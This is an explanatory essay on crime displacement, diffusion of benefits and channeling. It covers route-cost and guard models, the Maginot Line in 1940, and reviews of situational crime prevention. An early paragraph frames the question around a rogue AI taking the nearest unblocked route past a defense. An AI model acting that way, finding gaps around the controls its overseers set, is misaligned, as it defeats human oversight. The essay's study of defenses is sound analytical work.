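# Displacement, channeling and the value of defenses that attackers avoid

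## What a defense can still do once attackers go around it

Displacement occurs when a defense blocks attackers and they switch to another place, time, target, method or offense. The term comes from criminology, where researchers have argued since the 1970s over whether locks, cameras and patrols prevent crime or merely move it. Generals, airport authorities and software engineers face much the same question of whether money spent on a defense is wasted if attackers avoid it.

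People also ask whether a rogue AI would take another route when it meets a defense. A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and acts against their control. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes a related worry. If someone penalizes an AI for one bad action, the next-best action by the AI's own criterion may be a very similar one that the penalty doesn't cover. The entry concerns penalties on an AI's goals, and people dispute how far the idea applies to defenses in the world. Part of the answer depends on the more general question of a defense's residual value, meaning what it is still worth to the defender once attackers avoid it.

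### How attackers move

*Mythbuster*, a briefing by the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), uses the example of a train station pickpocket throughout. When police begin to patrol the station, the pickpocket can wait until the patrol ends (a change of time), go to a bus station or a shopping street (place), turn from students to the elderly (target), distract victims instead of robbing them unnoticed (method), or switch to shoplifting (offense). Offenders can also combine these moves. *Displacement* (Hesseling, 1994) points out that a burglar may change neighborhood, tactics and working hours all at once.

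Barnes (1995), in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, credits those five forms to a 1976 article by the criminologist Thomas Reppetto, and a sixth to a 1990 work by Robert Barr and Ken Pease. In the sixth form, a new offender takes the place of the old one, as when police arrest a street dealer and somebody else takes over the corner. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police, prefers to call this offender replacement and keeps "displacement" for changes that offenders themselves make. The two call for different remedies, because displacement can follow when someone blocks a route but leaves the attackers at large, whereas replacement happens when the attackers are gone but the route is still open for others to use.

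Where to stop counting is partly a matter of definition. Barnes imagines young offenders who rob convenience stores because bank vaults became too hard to break into years before they started out. None of them ever tried a bank. Does that count as displacement? On a loose enough definition displacement is inevitable, and on a strict enough one it is close to impossible, so the claim that "crime just moves" means little until someone says which moves count and over how long. (Guerette's reading of the evaluations is that displacement is the exception, and usually partial when it does occur.)

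### When crime falls where nobody put a defense

Crime can also fall, rather than rise, beyond the places, people, offenses or times that a measure targets. Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, called this "diffusion of benefits". Other researchers had already noticed such falls and called them halo, free-rider or multiplier effects, generally without seeing that these were the same phenomenon.

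Clarke and Weisburd propose two ways a defense can reduce crime beyond the targets it protects. The first, which they call deterrence, is that offenders overestimate how far the risk of getting caught extends. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism dropped sharply across the fleet. The company had also taken one of the camera buses around local schools, where children learned that cameras could identify them but not how few buses had any. The second is discouragement, where the effort no longer seems worth the reward. On one British housing estate, burglars targeted the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. A project removed the meters only from homes that had already been burgled, yet the risk of burglary fell across the estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding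 a meter in any given home.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Clarke and Weisburd report that annoying phone calls fell by about 20% in parts of New Jersey after the arrival of Caller-ID, a device that shows the caller's number, although only 1 to 2% of customers had one. Hesseling notes that the phone company also gave customers a way to trace their last call, so Caller-ID may not have caused the whole drop. The evidence from the London Underground is even more doubtful. Clarke and Weisburd cite a 1979 study in which theft and robbery fell both at stations with new cameras and at nearby stations without them, which they suggest was due to diffusion. Hesseling cites a 1980 study of cameras at four Underground stations, quite possibly the same ones, whose author concluded that some of the crime had moved to nearby stations.

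Both mechanisms depend on offenders not knowing which targets are protected. A vandal who knew which buses had cameras would pick one of the others, and a burglar with a list of the remaining coin meters would go straight to them. This kind of diffusion disappears against a fully informed attacker, so a cautious estimate of residual value should leave it out.

### The cost of the cheapest route

People who argue that a defense still has value after attackers go around it usually claim one or more of three things: attackers have fewer routes left, the remaining routes are harder to use, and attacks now concentrate where defenders can watch. Channeling means causing that concentration on purpose, by making other routes harder to use so that attackers take one the defender has chosen or expects.

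Closing some routes does little by itself to hinder an attacker who knows them all, since he needs only one. It does more against people who knew only one way in. EUCPN similarly distinguishes occasional offenders, who often give up, from organized groups, who have the knowledge, money and contacts to find another way.

Barnes argues that prevention can succeed even if displacement is both inevitable and complete, because offenders who must change their methods move toward crimes they know less well. Somebody who switches from forging checks to credit-card fraud needs new skills and faces a higher chance of failure or arrest on the first few tries. Hesseling describes a case that fits this argument. After London post offices put up security screens between cashier and customer, robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985. Failed attempts rose, mostly because robbers had switched to making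 firearm threats at the screen, which worked less well because it is harder to bluff from behind a barrier.

How much can a defender gain this way against an attacker who knows everything? Suppose a burglar can reach a safe through the door with a difficulty of 10, through a window with a difficulty of 14 or over the roof with a difficulty of 20. Difficulty can mean hours, money, risk of arrest or some mixture. The burglar knows all three values and takes the easiest route. The owner now reinforces the door, raising its difficulty from 10 to 20.

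| What the owner does | Door | Window | Roof | Burglar's cheapest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| Hardens the door by 10 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 14 |
| Hardens the door by 7 and the window by 3 | 17 | 17 | 20 | 17 |
| Hardens the safe by 10 | 20 | 24 | 30 | 20 |

The burglar goes to the window and pays 14. The owner added 10 to the door and got 4 for it. Write *h* for the amount of hardening, *c*₁ for the cost of the cheapest route and *c*₂ for the cost of the next one:

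gain = min(*h*, *c*₂ − *c*₁)

Bricking up the door would gain the same 4. Hardening the roof would gain nothing, because the burglar was never going to use it. So the complaint that attackers will just go around is right about 6 of the 10 units spent on the door, but the other 4 still make breaking in harder. An owner who splits the same 10 units between door and window does better, raising the difficulty of the easiest way in to 17. The first 4 units all go to the door and raise it by 4. From 14 upward, the owner has to harden door and window together, so the other 6 units raise it by only 3. Above 20, he would have to harden the roof as well.

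Hardening the safe by 10 raises the burglar's cheapest cost by the full 10, from 10 to 20, because all three routes lead to it. The door, window and roof are alternative routes, whereas opening the safe is a necessary step, part of every route. Hardening a necessary step also helps when the owner doesn't know all the routes. Suppose there is a cellar hatch he has never noticed, with a cost of 11. Hardening the door then gains him only 1, though he believes it gains 4. Hardening the safe instead still gains him 10, because the hatch leads to the same safe and the door remains the cheapest way in.

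Swedish banks had seen check forgery grow, and from 1971 anyone paying by check had to show identification. The requirement applied at a step forgers could not avoid. They could vary the shop, the hour and the amount, but they eventually had to present the check to somebody. Forgeries fell, and Hesseling reports that the researchers found no displacement to other crimes. However, whether a step is necessary depends on the attacker's goal. Every forged check has to pass a cashier, but a forger who simply wants money could have turned to burglary. Similarly, a burglar doesn't need to open a safe on the premises if he can carry it out through the window and open it at home.

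Whether raising the cost of an attack stops it depends on how much the attacker stands to gain. If the contents of the safe are worth 12 to the burglar, hardening the door keeps him home. If they are worth 18, he climbs through the window instead, but hardening the safe would stop him. If they are worth 30, no defense in the table stops him, and the owner can only make the burglary more expensive.

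The model gives each route a single number, which is crude. *Understanding crime displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) calls the whole set of opportunities, costs and benefits attached to a crime its "choice-structuring properties", and two crimes that bring in the same money may not be substitutes for the person committing them. The model therefore understates what a defense achieves against ordinary criminals. It can also overstate the gain, because the numbers change as offenders learn. Barnes warns that a measure which forces only a minor change lets offenders learn the new method at a comfortable pace and may widen their repertoire. If a burglar gets better at windows with practice and the window's number falls from 14 to 11, the gain from hardening the door shrinks from 4 to 1.

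### Watching fewer routes

An avoided defense can also help the defender decide where to look. Suppose a building has twelve guards and six routes in, all equally attractive to an intruder. If the guards are spread evenly, each route has two. If each guard independently has a 20% chance of spotting an intruder on their route, both miss him with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the chance of detection is 36%.

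The owner closes four of the routes and moves all the guards to the other two. Each open route now has six guards. The probability that all six miss an intruder is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, so detection rises to about 74%. The owner gets this improvement without hiring anyone, even if no intruder ever tries the closed routes. A skeptic would cite the resulting count of zero attacks stopped there as proof that closing them was pointless.

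This result depends on two assumptions that a clever attacker would target. The first is that the closed routes stay closed. If an intruder can reopen one, he meets no guards there, and the chance of detection falls to zero, below the 36% the owner started with. Concentrating the guards still improves detection on average as long as the chance that an intruder reopens a route is below 51%. The second assumption is that the owner knows every open route. If there is a seventh entrance that appears on nobody's plan, the guards will miss an intruder who uses it in either arrangement.

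The guards' independence also matters. If all six watch the same monitor, or the same disguise fools them all, they may detect intruders little more often than one guard would, about 20% of the time.

### Attacks, harm and the one that must not succeed

Whether this counts as success depends on what the defender measures. The obvious measure is the number of attacks. Guerette gives a simple example in which a project prevents 100 crimes in its target area but displacement adds 50 in a comparison area, leaving a net reduction of 50, or half the original benefit.

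A defense that displaces crime can still reduce harm, even if the total number of offenses stays the same. Barr and Pease called displacement benign when the new pattern of crime does less damage than the old, and malign when it does more. It is benign when robbers turn to petty theft, or when a street drug market moves from a residential area to a remote one. A shift from burglary to armed robbery would be malign, and a defender who only counted incidents would miss the added harm. Guerette suggests that even moving every offense from vulnerable victims to less vulnerable ones could be worthwhile, though he concedes that this raises ethical problems.

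When a single successful attack would be catastrophic, the chance that at least one succeeds matters more than the average number that do. In the guard example, if ten intruders try the building one after another and the guards stop everyone they spot, closing the four routes raises detection from 36% to 74% and cuts the average number who get through from about 6.4 to about 2.6. But the chance that at least one gets through falls only from above 99.99% to about 95%, so an owner who can't tolerate a single success has gained very little.

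The result is different if there is only one intruder and he can't try again once caught. His chance of success falls from 64% to 26%, so the same guards in the same positions have cut the danger by more than half. A defender who fears a single catastrophe therefore has to ask how many tries the attacker gets and whether he loses anything by failing.

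## The Maginot Line and the German attack of 1940

France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its border with Germany, in the 1930s. French planners wanted the Germans to avoid it and attack through Belgium, where France's best troops would meet them. In May 1940 the German army did go around the northern end of the line and through Belgium, but its main force used a part of the country that the French were barely watching. Six weeks later France had lost. People have used the line's name ever since for an expensive defense that an enemy simply avoids, though this overlooks what the planners intended.

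### What France wanted from the forts

Between the wars Germany had about 70 million people and France about 40 million. The French army relied on conscripts and reservists and needed two to three weeks to call them up and position them. Kang Jie Ng's paper on French defense policy, *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”*, reports that the deaths and missing births of the First World War cut the yearly intake of recruits from 1936 to 1940 to about half of what it should have been. A sudden German attack could have taken the mines and factories of Lorraine, close to the border, before most of the French army was in uniform.

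France built the forts to prevent that. Behind concrete, a small number of men could hold a long stretch of border, freeing the rest to fight elsewhere. Marshal Philippe Pétain, the French hero of the First World War, expected the troops on the line to hold the border while most of the mobile forces moved into Belgium. According to EBSCO's *Maginot Line Is Built*, the French believed that the strength of the forts would invite a German attack in Belgium, and that defending Belgium might be the only way to bring Britain into the war. Defending Belgium would also keep the fighting off French soil.

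This plan explains why the strongest forts stopped short of the Belgian border. Belgium was an ally until 1936, and a wall of forts along their shared border would have looked like a decision to abandon it. Much of the ground there was also too wet for deep tunnels. France later added lighter works in the north, but EBSCO reports that most French citizens believed the line ran all the way to the English Channel.

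The strong part of the Maginot Line ran from Longuyon, opposite Luxembourg, to the Rhine at Lauterbourg, and machine-gun posts covered the Rhine itself. In *What Was The Maginot Line?*, an extract from his 2025 book, the historian Kevin Passmore counts 19 artillery forts and 32 smaller infantry forts funded by laws of 1930 and 1934, with many bunkers and shelters in the gaps. The largest fort, Hackenberg, had a crew of about 1,000 and tunnels up to 96 meters underground. The fort cost over 170 million francs without its guns, or about €135 million in 2024 prices.

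Ng puts the cost of the whole line at about 5.3 billion francs. Cardiff University's *The Maginot Line*, a page about a research project, gives over €7 billion in today's prices for the forts on the German and Italian borders together. By comparison, the French rearmament programs of 1936 and 1938 came to 26 billion francs, and in 1938 the navy set aside 2.2 billion for a single base in North Africa. By 1940 France had more tanks facing Germany than Germany had in total, about 3,250 against 2,500, which weakens the postwar criticism that France should have bought tanks instead of building the line. The criticism has more force for the years before 1936, when, as Ng notes, only fortifications received substantial funding over several years.

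### Obstacles that turn an attacker

Armies use obstacles in much the same way on a smaller scale. Under US Army doctrine, an obstacle can break up an attacking force's formation, hold the force in place, stop it, or turn it onto another line of advance. To turn an attacker, engineers anchor one end of the obstacle on ground he can't easily cross, make it strong enough to discourage him from going through, and leave him an easier way around. The defender aims his guns where that route leads.

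The doctrine also requires troops to keep every obstacle under observation and within range of their weapons. Barbed wire delays a soldier with cutters for a few minutes, which matters mainly if someone is shooting at him. The French followed this rule on the line. Machine guns and antitank guns covered the rows of steel rails in front of the forts, each fort could shell the ground on top of its neighbor, and infantry known as interval troops held the gaps between forts.

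A defender who uses an obstacle to divert the enemy must also guard the way around it. The obstacle offers no protection there, so the defense depends on the troops waiting and on whether the defender has guessed the route correctly. If he has guessed wrong, he may be worse off than if he had built nothing, because he has pushed the enemy toward a place where he is weak.

The Germans had two main routes into France north of the forts. One crossed the flat country of central Belgium, which they had used in 1914. The other led through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills in Luxembourg, southern Belgium and northern France, and then over the Meuse River near the French town of Sedan. They could also have tried to pass south of the line, through Switzerland.

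### The advance into Belgium

General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied supreme commander, was sure the Germans would come across the Belgian plain. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, describes three versions of Gamelin's plan to meet them, each taking Allied troops farther from France.

| Version | Date | Where the Allies would make their stand | Position of the French Seventh Army |
|---|---|---|---|
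| Escaut plan | September 1939 | The Escaut River in western Belgium | Much of it in reserve near Reims |
| Dyle plan | November 1939 | The Dyle River, 65 to 95 km farther east | The northern end of the front, near Antwerp |
| Breda variant | March 1940 | The Dyle, with an extension into the Netherlands | Breda, about 48 km farther still |

Gamelin worried that Germany had more divisions (formations of very roughly 15,000 men) than France, and he hoped to make up the difference with 22 Belgian divisions and 10 Dutch ones. He also feared that Britain would leave the war if Germany occupied Belgium and the Netherlands. His plan gave the Allies a numerical advantage, with 151 divisions to Germany's 135 by May.

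In exchange, Gamelin gave up his reserve. The force for Belgium grew from 15 divisions to 30, including the best mechanized units (Intersec, 2024). He had first kept the Seventh Army near Reims so that it could go wherever the Germans broke through, but now it had a fixed destination at the far end of the front. General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the northeastern front, protested that the Germans might attack mainly in the center and that the change took away the troops he would need to stop them. Gamelin answered that he could not abandon the Netherlands.

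His guess about the Germans had been right at first, because their early plans put the main effort in the north. But Hitler found this too predictable, and in January 1940 papers describing the plan fell into Belgian hands. The Germans eventually adopted General Erich von Manstein's proposal to send the main force through the Ardennes while a second force attacked in the north and held the Allies there. HistoryNet's review of *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, by the historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, compares the northern attack to a "matador's cloak".

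By sending so many Allied troops into Belgium to guard the other open route, Gamelin made Manstein's route more attractive. The farther those troops advanced, the more of them the Germans could trap by breaking through behind them and driving to the sea.

### Warnings about the Ardennes

French commanders believed that the Ardennes forest and the Meuse would slow an army down, and Passmore explains that the fortifications around Sedan had only to delay the Germans until reinforcements arrived. This was a reasonable way to guard an unlikely route with few troops, as long as there were reinforcements to send. But once the Seventh Army had left for Breda, it would be some 240 km from the decisive fighting.

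Some of the French had considered the danger. In October 1939 Gamelin mentioned a possible attack through Luxembourg and the Ardennes that would then turn south behind the forts. Allied leaders did not pursue the idea when they discussed the plan in November. Shuster cites Ernest May's history *Strange Victory*, which argues that French intelligence had found many clues to an attack through the Ardennes, but nobody put them together. Intelligence officers concentrated on counting German divisions and paid much less attention to where Germany meant to use them. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, General Charles Huntziger, whose Second Army held the Sedan sector, said on 7 May he did not believe the Germans would ever consider attacking there.

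The right clues are easier to pick out afterward, and the Germans had also planted false ones. Weapons and Warfare's *1st Lieutenant Germer's Engineer Assault Team Attack* describes how Army Group C, the force opposite the Maginot Line, pretended to be stronger than it was. Although it had no panzer (tank) divisions, some of its officers wore panzer uniforms in public, loudspeakers near the Swiss border played recordings of tank engines at night, and the same military train went back and forth through the yards at Freiburg in the dark. On 15 May a French intelligence colonel told the Swiss military attaché that an absolutely reliable source had confirmed a German attack on Switzerland for the 16th or 17th, but Germany never attacked Switzerland.

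The deception helped keep French troops in the wrong place. When the campaign began, 36 French divisions were near the line, facing 19 German ones. According to TheCollector's *Why Did the Maginot Line Fail to Stop the 1940 Invasion*, the Germans sent about 45 divisions through the Ardennes, with most of their tanks. Ng writes that at the main point of this attack the French had three of their worst Series B divisions, the class that was last to get modern equipment. Only one of these, the 55th Infantry Division, was assigned to defend Sedan.

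### From the Dyle to Sedan

Germany attacked on 10 May. French and British troops moved into Belgium as planned and reached the Dyle with little trouble, and the Seventh Army reached the Breda area. In the first hours of the offensive, Allied observers reported columns of German tanks in the Ardennes, but Gamelin didn't change the plan. He had no alternative ready, and his best divisions were soon fighting in Belgium and couldn't easily withdraw.

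In the tank battles at Hannut and Gembloux, French mechanized divisions inflicted about as much damage as they took, and the Allies held the panzers on the Belgian plain. The French had predicted fairly accurately how a battle on their chosen ground would go, but the Germans had sent most of their tanks elsewhere.

On 13 May German infantry crossed the Meuse at Sedan, at Monthermé and at Dinant in Belgium. The panzer divisions followed and headed west for the Channel. France still had armored divisions, but they went into action scattered and short of fuel. Ng, who draws on Robert Doughty's study of French doctrine, *The Seeds of Disaster*, partly blames the "methodical battle", in which senior commanders planned every movement in advance and units waited for orders. This method takes time, and the plan for the Ardennes had assumed that the terrain would provide it.

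Even after the French command knew where the main German attack was, it misjudged where the attack was heading. Georges at first assumed that the Germans would turn southeast to take the Maginot Line from behind, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*. They drove to the coast instead and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. The British and French evacuated 338,000 men from Dunkirk but left most of their equipment behind. The Germans then turned south, broke the new French front on the Somme and the Aisne, and spread out across the country.

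### How the forts did under attack

The first fort to fall was La Ferté, at the western tip of the line, about 20 km from Sedan. It belonged to a later and weaker extension and had only machine guns and antitank guns. The Germans attacked it on 16 May, mostly to distract the French from the breakthrough. German engineers threw explosives into one of its turrets, the ammunition inside caught fire, and smoke spread through the tunnels. The commander asked permission to surrender, but his superiors ordered him to hold out. All 107 men died, most or all from carbon monoxide.

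The fort no longer mattered by then, since the whole French front along the Meuse had collapsed. Yet Georges had telephoned the local corps commander on 15 May to say that the area must hold no matter what. The French even moved heavy tanks from the fighting south of Sedan to relieve the fort, but the counterattack failed.

The Germans made their larger attacks on the line in June, after they had beaten the main French armies and cut off the forts from the rest of France. On 14 June they struck between Saint-Avold and Saarbrücken, in a sector where the French had only concrete blockhouses and machine-gun nests. They broke through as the French troops there retreated south, and in the next few days they took four small forts on either side of the gap. On 15 June another German army crossed the Rhine, where the defenses were thin. But the French stopped an attack near Wissembourg, and German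 attempts to take the main forts from behind failed. In the Alps, related fortifications helped the French hold off an Italian invasion.

1440 Review's *The Not-So-Great Wall Of France* (2021) counts 48 of the line's 53 defensive positions as still undefeated when the armistice took effect on 25 June. The five losses are probably La Ferté and the four small forts lost in June. If so, the count leaves out some works around Maubeuge, on the Belgian border, that the Germans also overran. The Critic's review of Passmore's book likewise calls the defense of the line far better than people generally believe.

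These results somewhat overstate the strength of the forts. By June the Germans had little need to capture the biggest ones, and they never attacked them with the panzer divisions and air power they had used at Sedan. Nobody knows how Hackenberg would have held up against such an attack. The breakthrough near Saarbrücken also shows how much the forts depended on the troops between them, because the Germans could advance through the gaps once the infantry left.

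### Did the line help or hurt?

Many historians now think that the line worked and that the army failed elsewhere. Robert Kirchubel, a military historian at Purdue University, says in HowStuffWorks' *Why the Massive Maginot Line Failed to Stop Hitler* that France built the line to stop an attack like those of the First World War, and that it did what it was supposed to do. J.E. Kaufmann and H.W. Kaufmann, who wrote a history of the fortifications, argue that the line gave the army time to mobilize and let it gather its best troops on the Belgian border. Shuster traces the defeat to Gamelin, who planned for the most likely German attack and hardly at all for the most dangerous one.

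The German plans partly support this view, because none of the main proposals called for a frontal assault on the forts. But Germany had also gone through Belgium in 1914, when older forts protected the same border, so the Maginot Line can't be the only reason it went that way again.

The opposing case is more about soldiers than money. France built the forts partly so that fewer soldiers could hold the border, but kept almost twice as many divisions there as the Germans did. Passmore reports that nearly half of France's two million front-line soldiers were serving on the line at any given time during the war. If the French had matched the 19 German divisions opposite, they would have freed 17 divisions, more than the 15 extra that Gamelin found for Belgium by using up his reserve. Ng argues that the forts had moved the main battle to Belgium, yet the French still tied up troops in a sector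 that the forts had made irrelevant.

In defense of the French, they didn't know that the Germans had only 19 divisions facing the line, and the forts needed infantry around them. Neither point explains why so many French divisions stayed there after the Germans had crossed the Meuse. The article on La Ferté contrasts this with 1914, when General Joseph Joffre also had his armies in the wrong place. He took troops from behind the forts in the east, sent them west by train, and stopped the Germans at the Marne. The Weapons and Warfare account of the Sedan sector, however, argues that Joffre had time to correct his mistake and that Gamelin had too little. The panzers moved much faster than the armies of 1914, so a transfer that began after 13 May might well have come too late. But Gamelin could have moved some of those divisions before the attack, or at least kept the Seventh Army at Reims.

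Whether the line made the French overconfident is harder to settle. Passmore rejects the familiar view that France was defeated because a "Maginot mentality" had made its generals passive, since the advance into Belgium owed much to officers who disliked standing on the defensive. The mistake about the Ardennes also came mainly from too much faith in hills, trees and a river as obstacles, and French generals could have made it even if the line had never been built. The fight for La Ferté is better evidence that the line did harm. Commanders cared so much about the line's reputation that they sent tanks to save a minor part of it while the Germans were winning the war nearby.

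The line could still have helped after the Germans went around it. German generals worried that the French would gather troops behind its northern end and strike the side of the panzer columns as they passed. General Fedor von Bock, who commanded the northern attack, mocked the planners for routing the breakthrough within 10 miles of the forts and hoping that the French would "watch inertly". The French had the forts and divisions for such a strike but never seriously attempted one.

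## How often crime moves after locks, lighting and redesign

The effect of defenses is easier to study in crime than in the campaign of 1940, which historians cannot rerun without the forts. Criminologists can compare the many housing estates, shops and parking lots that get new locks or lamps with those that don't. These measures are forms of situational crime prevention, which aims to reduce crime by making particular offenses harder, riskier or less rewarding, without trying to change the offenders. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is one of the fullest counts of what happens to crime after such measures.

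### What 574 checks found

The review began with more than 200 evaluations and kept the 102 that gave any evidence about displacement or diffusion. It left out projects built around police tactics, which have their own literature. An evaluation could check for displacement or diffusion in several ways, such as by looking at surrounding streets, other offenses or other hours, and the 102 evaluations contained 574 such checks. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers read each check independently and recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. This test is loose, because a rise in burglary on the next estate could count as displacement even if nobody knew who the burglars were.

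The published breakdown covers 572 of the checks:

| What might have changed | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offense | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Displacement and diffusion are about equally common in the bottom row, which most people quote, but only because diffusion is well ahead in the checks of place. In the other 300 checks, displacement turned up in 28% and diffusion in 17%. The claim that benefits spread at least as often as crime moves is therefore fair for neighboring streets but misleading for other offenses, targets, methods or hours.

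The highest rate of displacement, 36% for changes of time, comes from 11 cases, and three fewer would have lowered it to the average. Researchers may also have looked for a change of hours mainly where they already suspected one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing treats all these percentages as a general guide, because many evaluations were too weakly designed for confident conclusions and a few gave no data to support their findings.

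Two earlier reviews had reached similar conclusions. Guerette's guide for the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that 30 of the 33 studies in John Eck's 1993 review found little or no displacement, and that 40% of the 55 studies in Hesseling's 1994 review found none. The other 60% of Hesseling's studies did find some, which seems much worse than the 26% of checks in Guerette and Bowers's review. Much of the gap could come from what each review counted. Hesseling counted studies, while Guerette and Bowers counted checks, with an average of between five and six per evaluation. An evaluation needs only one positive check to have found some displacement, so the share of evaluations that found it could be far above 26%.

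### Setting displacement against the gain

A yes-or-no count of displacement gives one extra burglary nearby the same weight as a large shift in crime. To measure how much of the reduction in crime was cancelled by displacement, an evaluator needs the number of crimes before and after the change, both in the protected area and around it. Guerette and Bowers could do this for only 13 of their 102 evaluations, and only for crime that moved to another place. Where crime did move, the amount was on average smaller than the reduction.

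The usual tool for this is the weighted displacement quotient, which Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced. It uses three areas. The target area has the defense, the buffer area lies around it, where displaced crime would most likely end up, and the control area shows what crime would probably have done anyway. Write *A*, *B* and *C* for the number of crimes in the target, buffer and control areas, with 0 for before and 1 for after:

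WDQ = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) ÷ (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

The numerator is the change in crime in the buffer relative to the control area, and the denominator is the same measure for the target. Suppose an estate, the target, gets new locks and gates, and crimes there fall from 200 a year to 120. In the surrounding streets, the buffer, they rise from 100 to 110, and in the control area they stay at 1,000.

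WDQ = (0.110 − 0.100) ÷ (0.120 − 0.200) = 0.01 ÷ −0.08 = −0.125

The estate has 80 fewer crimes and the buffer around it has 10 more, so displacement cancelled one eighth of the reduction. If crime in the control area had risen to 1,100, the 10% rise in the buffer would have matched the general trend, and the quotient would have been 0.

A value between 0 and −1 means that some crime moved but the project still did more good than harm. Below −1, the project did more harm than good, because the buffer lost more than the target gained. A value above 0 means that crime fell in the buffer as well. At 0.5, the buffer improved half as much as the target, and above 1 it improved more than the target.

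These readings hold only if crime in the target area fell relative to the control area. If crime rose in both the target and the buffer, the numerator and denominator would both be positive, and the quotient would look like diffusion. Bowers and Johnson therefore attribute displacement to a project only if crime fell in its target area, which makes sense because a project that prevented no crime there can't have moved any elsewhere.

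The quotient also comes without a margin of error. If crimes occur independently, two yearly counts of around 100 will often differ by about 14 by chance, so the 10 extra crimes around the estate may be due to chance. Guerette's slides, *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion*, list a related measure, the weighted displacement difference, which can be tested for statistical significance.

Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, applied the quotient to five housing sites in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C. The cities rebuilt them mostly under HOPE VI, a federal program to replace the worst public housing in the United States. She drew two rings around the sites, one out to 1,000 feet and the other from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. In Washington the quotients consistently pointed to diffusion. In Milwaukee they were mixed and some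 showed displacement, although the reduction in crime grew stronger over time. Cahill calls such results descriptive. She is also more cautious than Guerette about the wider literature and sees no consistent finding there on how likely displacement is.

### Why many offenders stay put

The criminologist Nick Tilley argues from a thought experiment that security reduces the total amount of crime. If everybody removed every lock and alarm, crime would surely go up, so adding them must have brought it down. People who expect all crime to move tend to assume instead that the total is fixed by how many criminals there are and how badly they want to offend. Tilley's argument seems right about security as a whole, but it doesn't show whether one more lock prevents a crime or moves it to a house next door that has no lock.

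The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing guide names three things that predict whether offenders will move: how motivated they are, how well they know other targets and methods, and whether they have other opportunities nearby.

Someone who steals to pay for drugs, or who makes a living from crime, has a strong reason to look for something else that pays about as well, but an opportunist usually doesn't. The guide's example is a casual shoplifter, who is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security. Similarly, hotel guests who steal alarm clocks won't seek out a hotel where the clocks aren't bolted down. Guerette's slides put career offenders at 6% of offenders and opportunists at 94%, but the 6% may commit far more than 6% of the crimes.

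Offenders also prefer places and methods they know. In an unfamiliar neighborhood, a burglar has to work out which houses are empty and how to get away. Displacement therefore becomes less likely with distance from the places an offender knows, which Eck calls "familiarity decay". Similarly, a person who knows only one way to steal may stop when it no longer works.

Even motivated, knowledgeable offenders need suitable targets elsewhere if they are to move. According to the guide, crime is likely to move just outside the protected area when that area was a "crime attractor", such as a drug market or a shopping mall that offenders travel to because they know its opportunities. This doesn't always follow, since the surrounding streets may not offer the same opportunities. In one lighting case, where a defense was removed, good alternatives were apparently close by. *Does darkness increase the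 risk of certain types of crime?* reports that theft from vehicles fell when local authorities in England and Wales switched off street lights after midnight, but that some of it moved elsewhere, perhaps because the thieves wanted to see what was in the cars.

After German laws required motorcyclists to wear helmets, stealing a motorcycle on impulse became harder, and thefts fell. Clarke and Weisburd report no substantial shift to stealing cars or bicycles. They suggest that neither offers the thrill of a motorcycle, that cars are generally harder to steal, and that bicycles are less practical for long distances.

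In interviews that Bennett and Wright published in 1984, 43% of burglars said they would look for another target if something prevented them from committing a burglary. Some of the others took it as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. These answers suggest that displacement is far from inevitable, but 43% is a large share, and the burglars who gave up for the day may have tried again later.

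The three predictors fit these cases, but researchers have mostly used them to explain results they already had. As of 2014, few if any had used them to forecast displacement and then checked the forecast. All three predictors also imply that attackers who are determined, skilled and have many other options are the most likely to move, so averages from ordinary crime are a poor guide to their behavior.

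### Why benefits spread

Besides the bus cameras and coin meters, Clarke and Weisburd describe other cases where offenders overestimated the risk or decided the effort was no longer worthwhile. A university library installed an electronic system to protect its books, and thefts of audiovisual cassettes, which the system could not detect, fell as much as thefts of books. When Australian banks strengthened their defenses in the late 1980s, robberies also fell at shops, gas stations and betting shops. In Birmingham, England, the authorities improved lighting and reduced crowding in the worst of the city-center markets, and thefts fell in the others too.

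After the University of Surrey put up a camera to watch its parking lots, thefts and damage there fell from 138 in one year to 65 in the next, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. They fell just as much in the one lot the camera didn't cover as in the three it did. Guards made three arrests soon after the camera went up, and the usual explanation is that thieves had heard about it but didn't know which lots it covered. But an evaluator who had used the uncovered lot as the control area would have concluded that the camera did nothing, and would have been right if some other change had reduced crime across the whole campus. A comparison with parking lots far from the university would help to tell these explanations apart.

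Guerette's slides describe "anticipatory benefits", where crime falls before a measure is in place, presumably because offenders have heard it is coming. Benefits can also wear off. Clarke and Weisburd note that some crackdowns on drunk driving lost their effect once drivers learned that the risk was smaller than they had thought, but argue that the temporary reduction may still have been worthwhile.

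Larger programs have produced spillovers too. The New Deal for Communities was a British program to improve deprived neighborhoods. Its evaluation found diffusion in 23% of 383 buffer zones, displacement in 2% and neither in the rest, according to the guide. Crime switched to other offenses in at most 5% of the zones, and the benefits extended to other offenses in 21 to 25%, although the situational reviews look less favorable on changes of offense.

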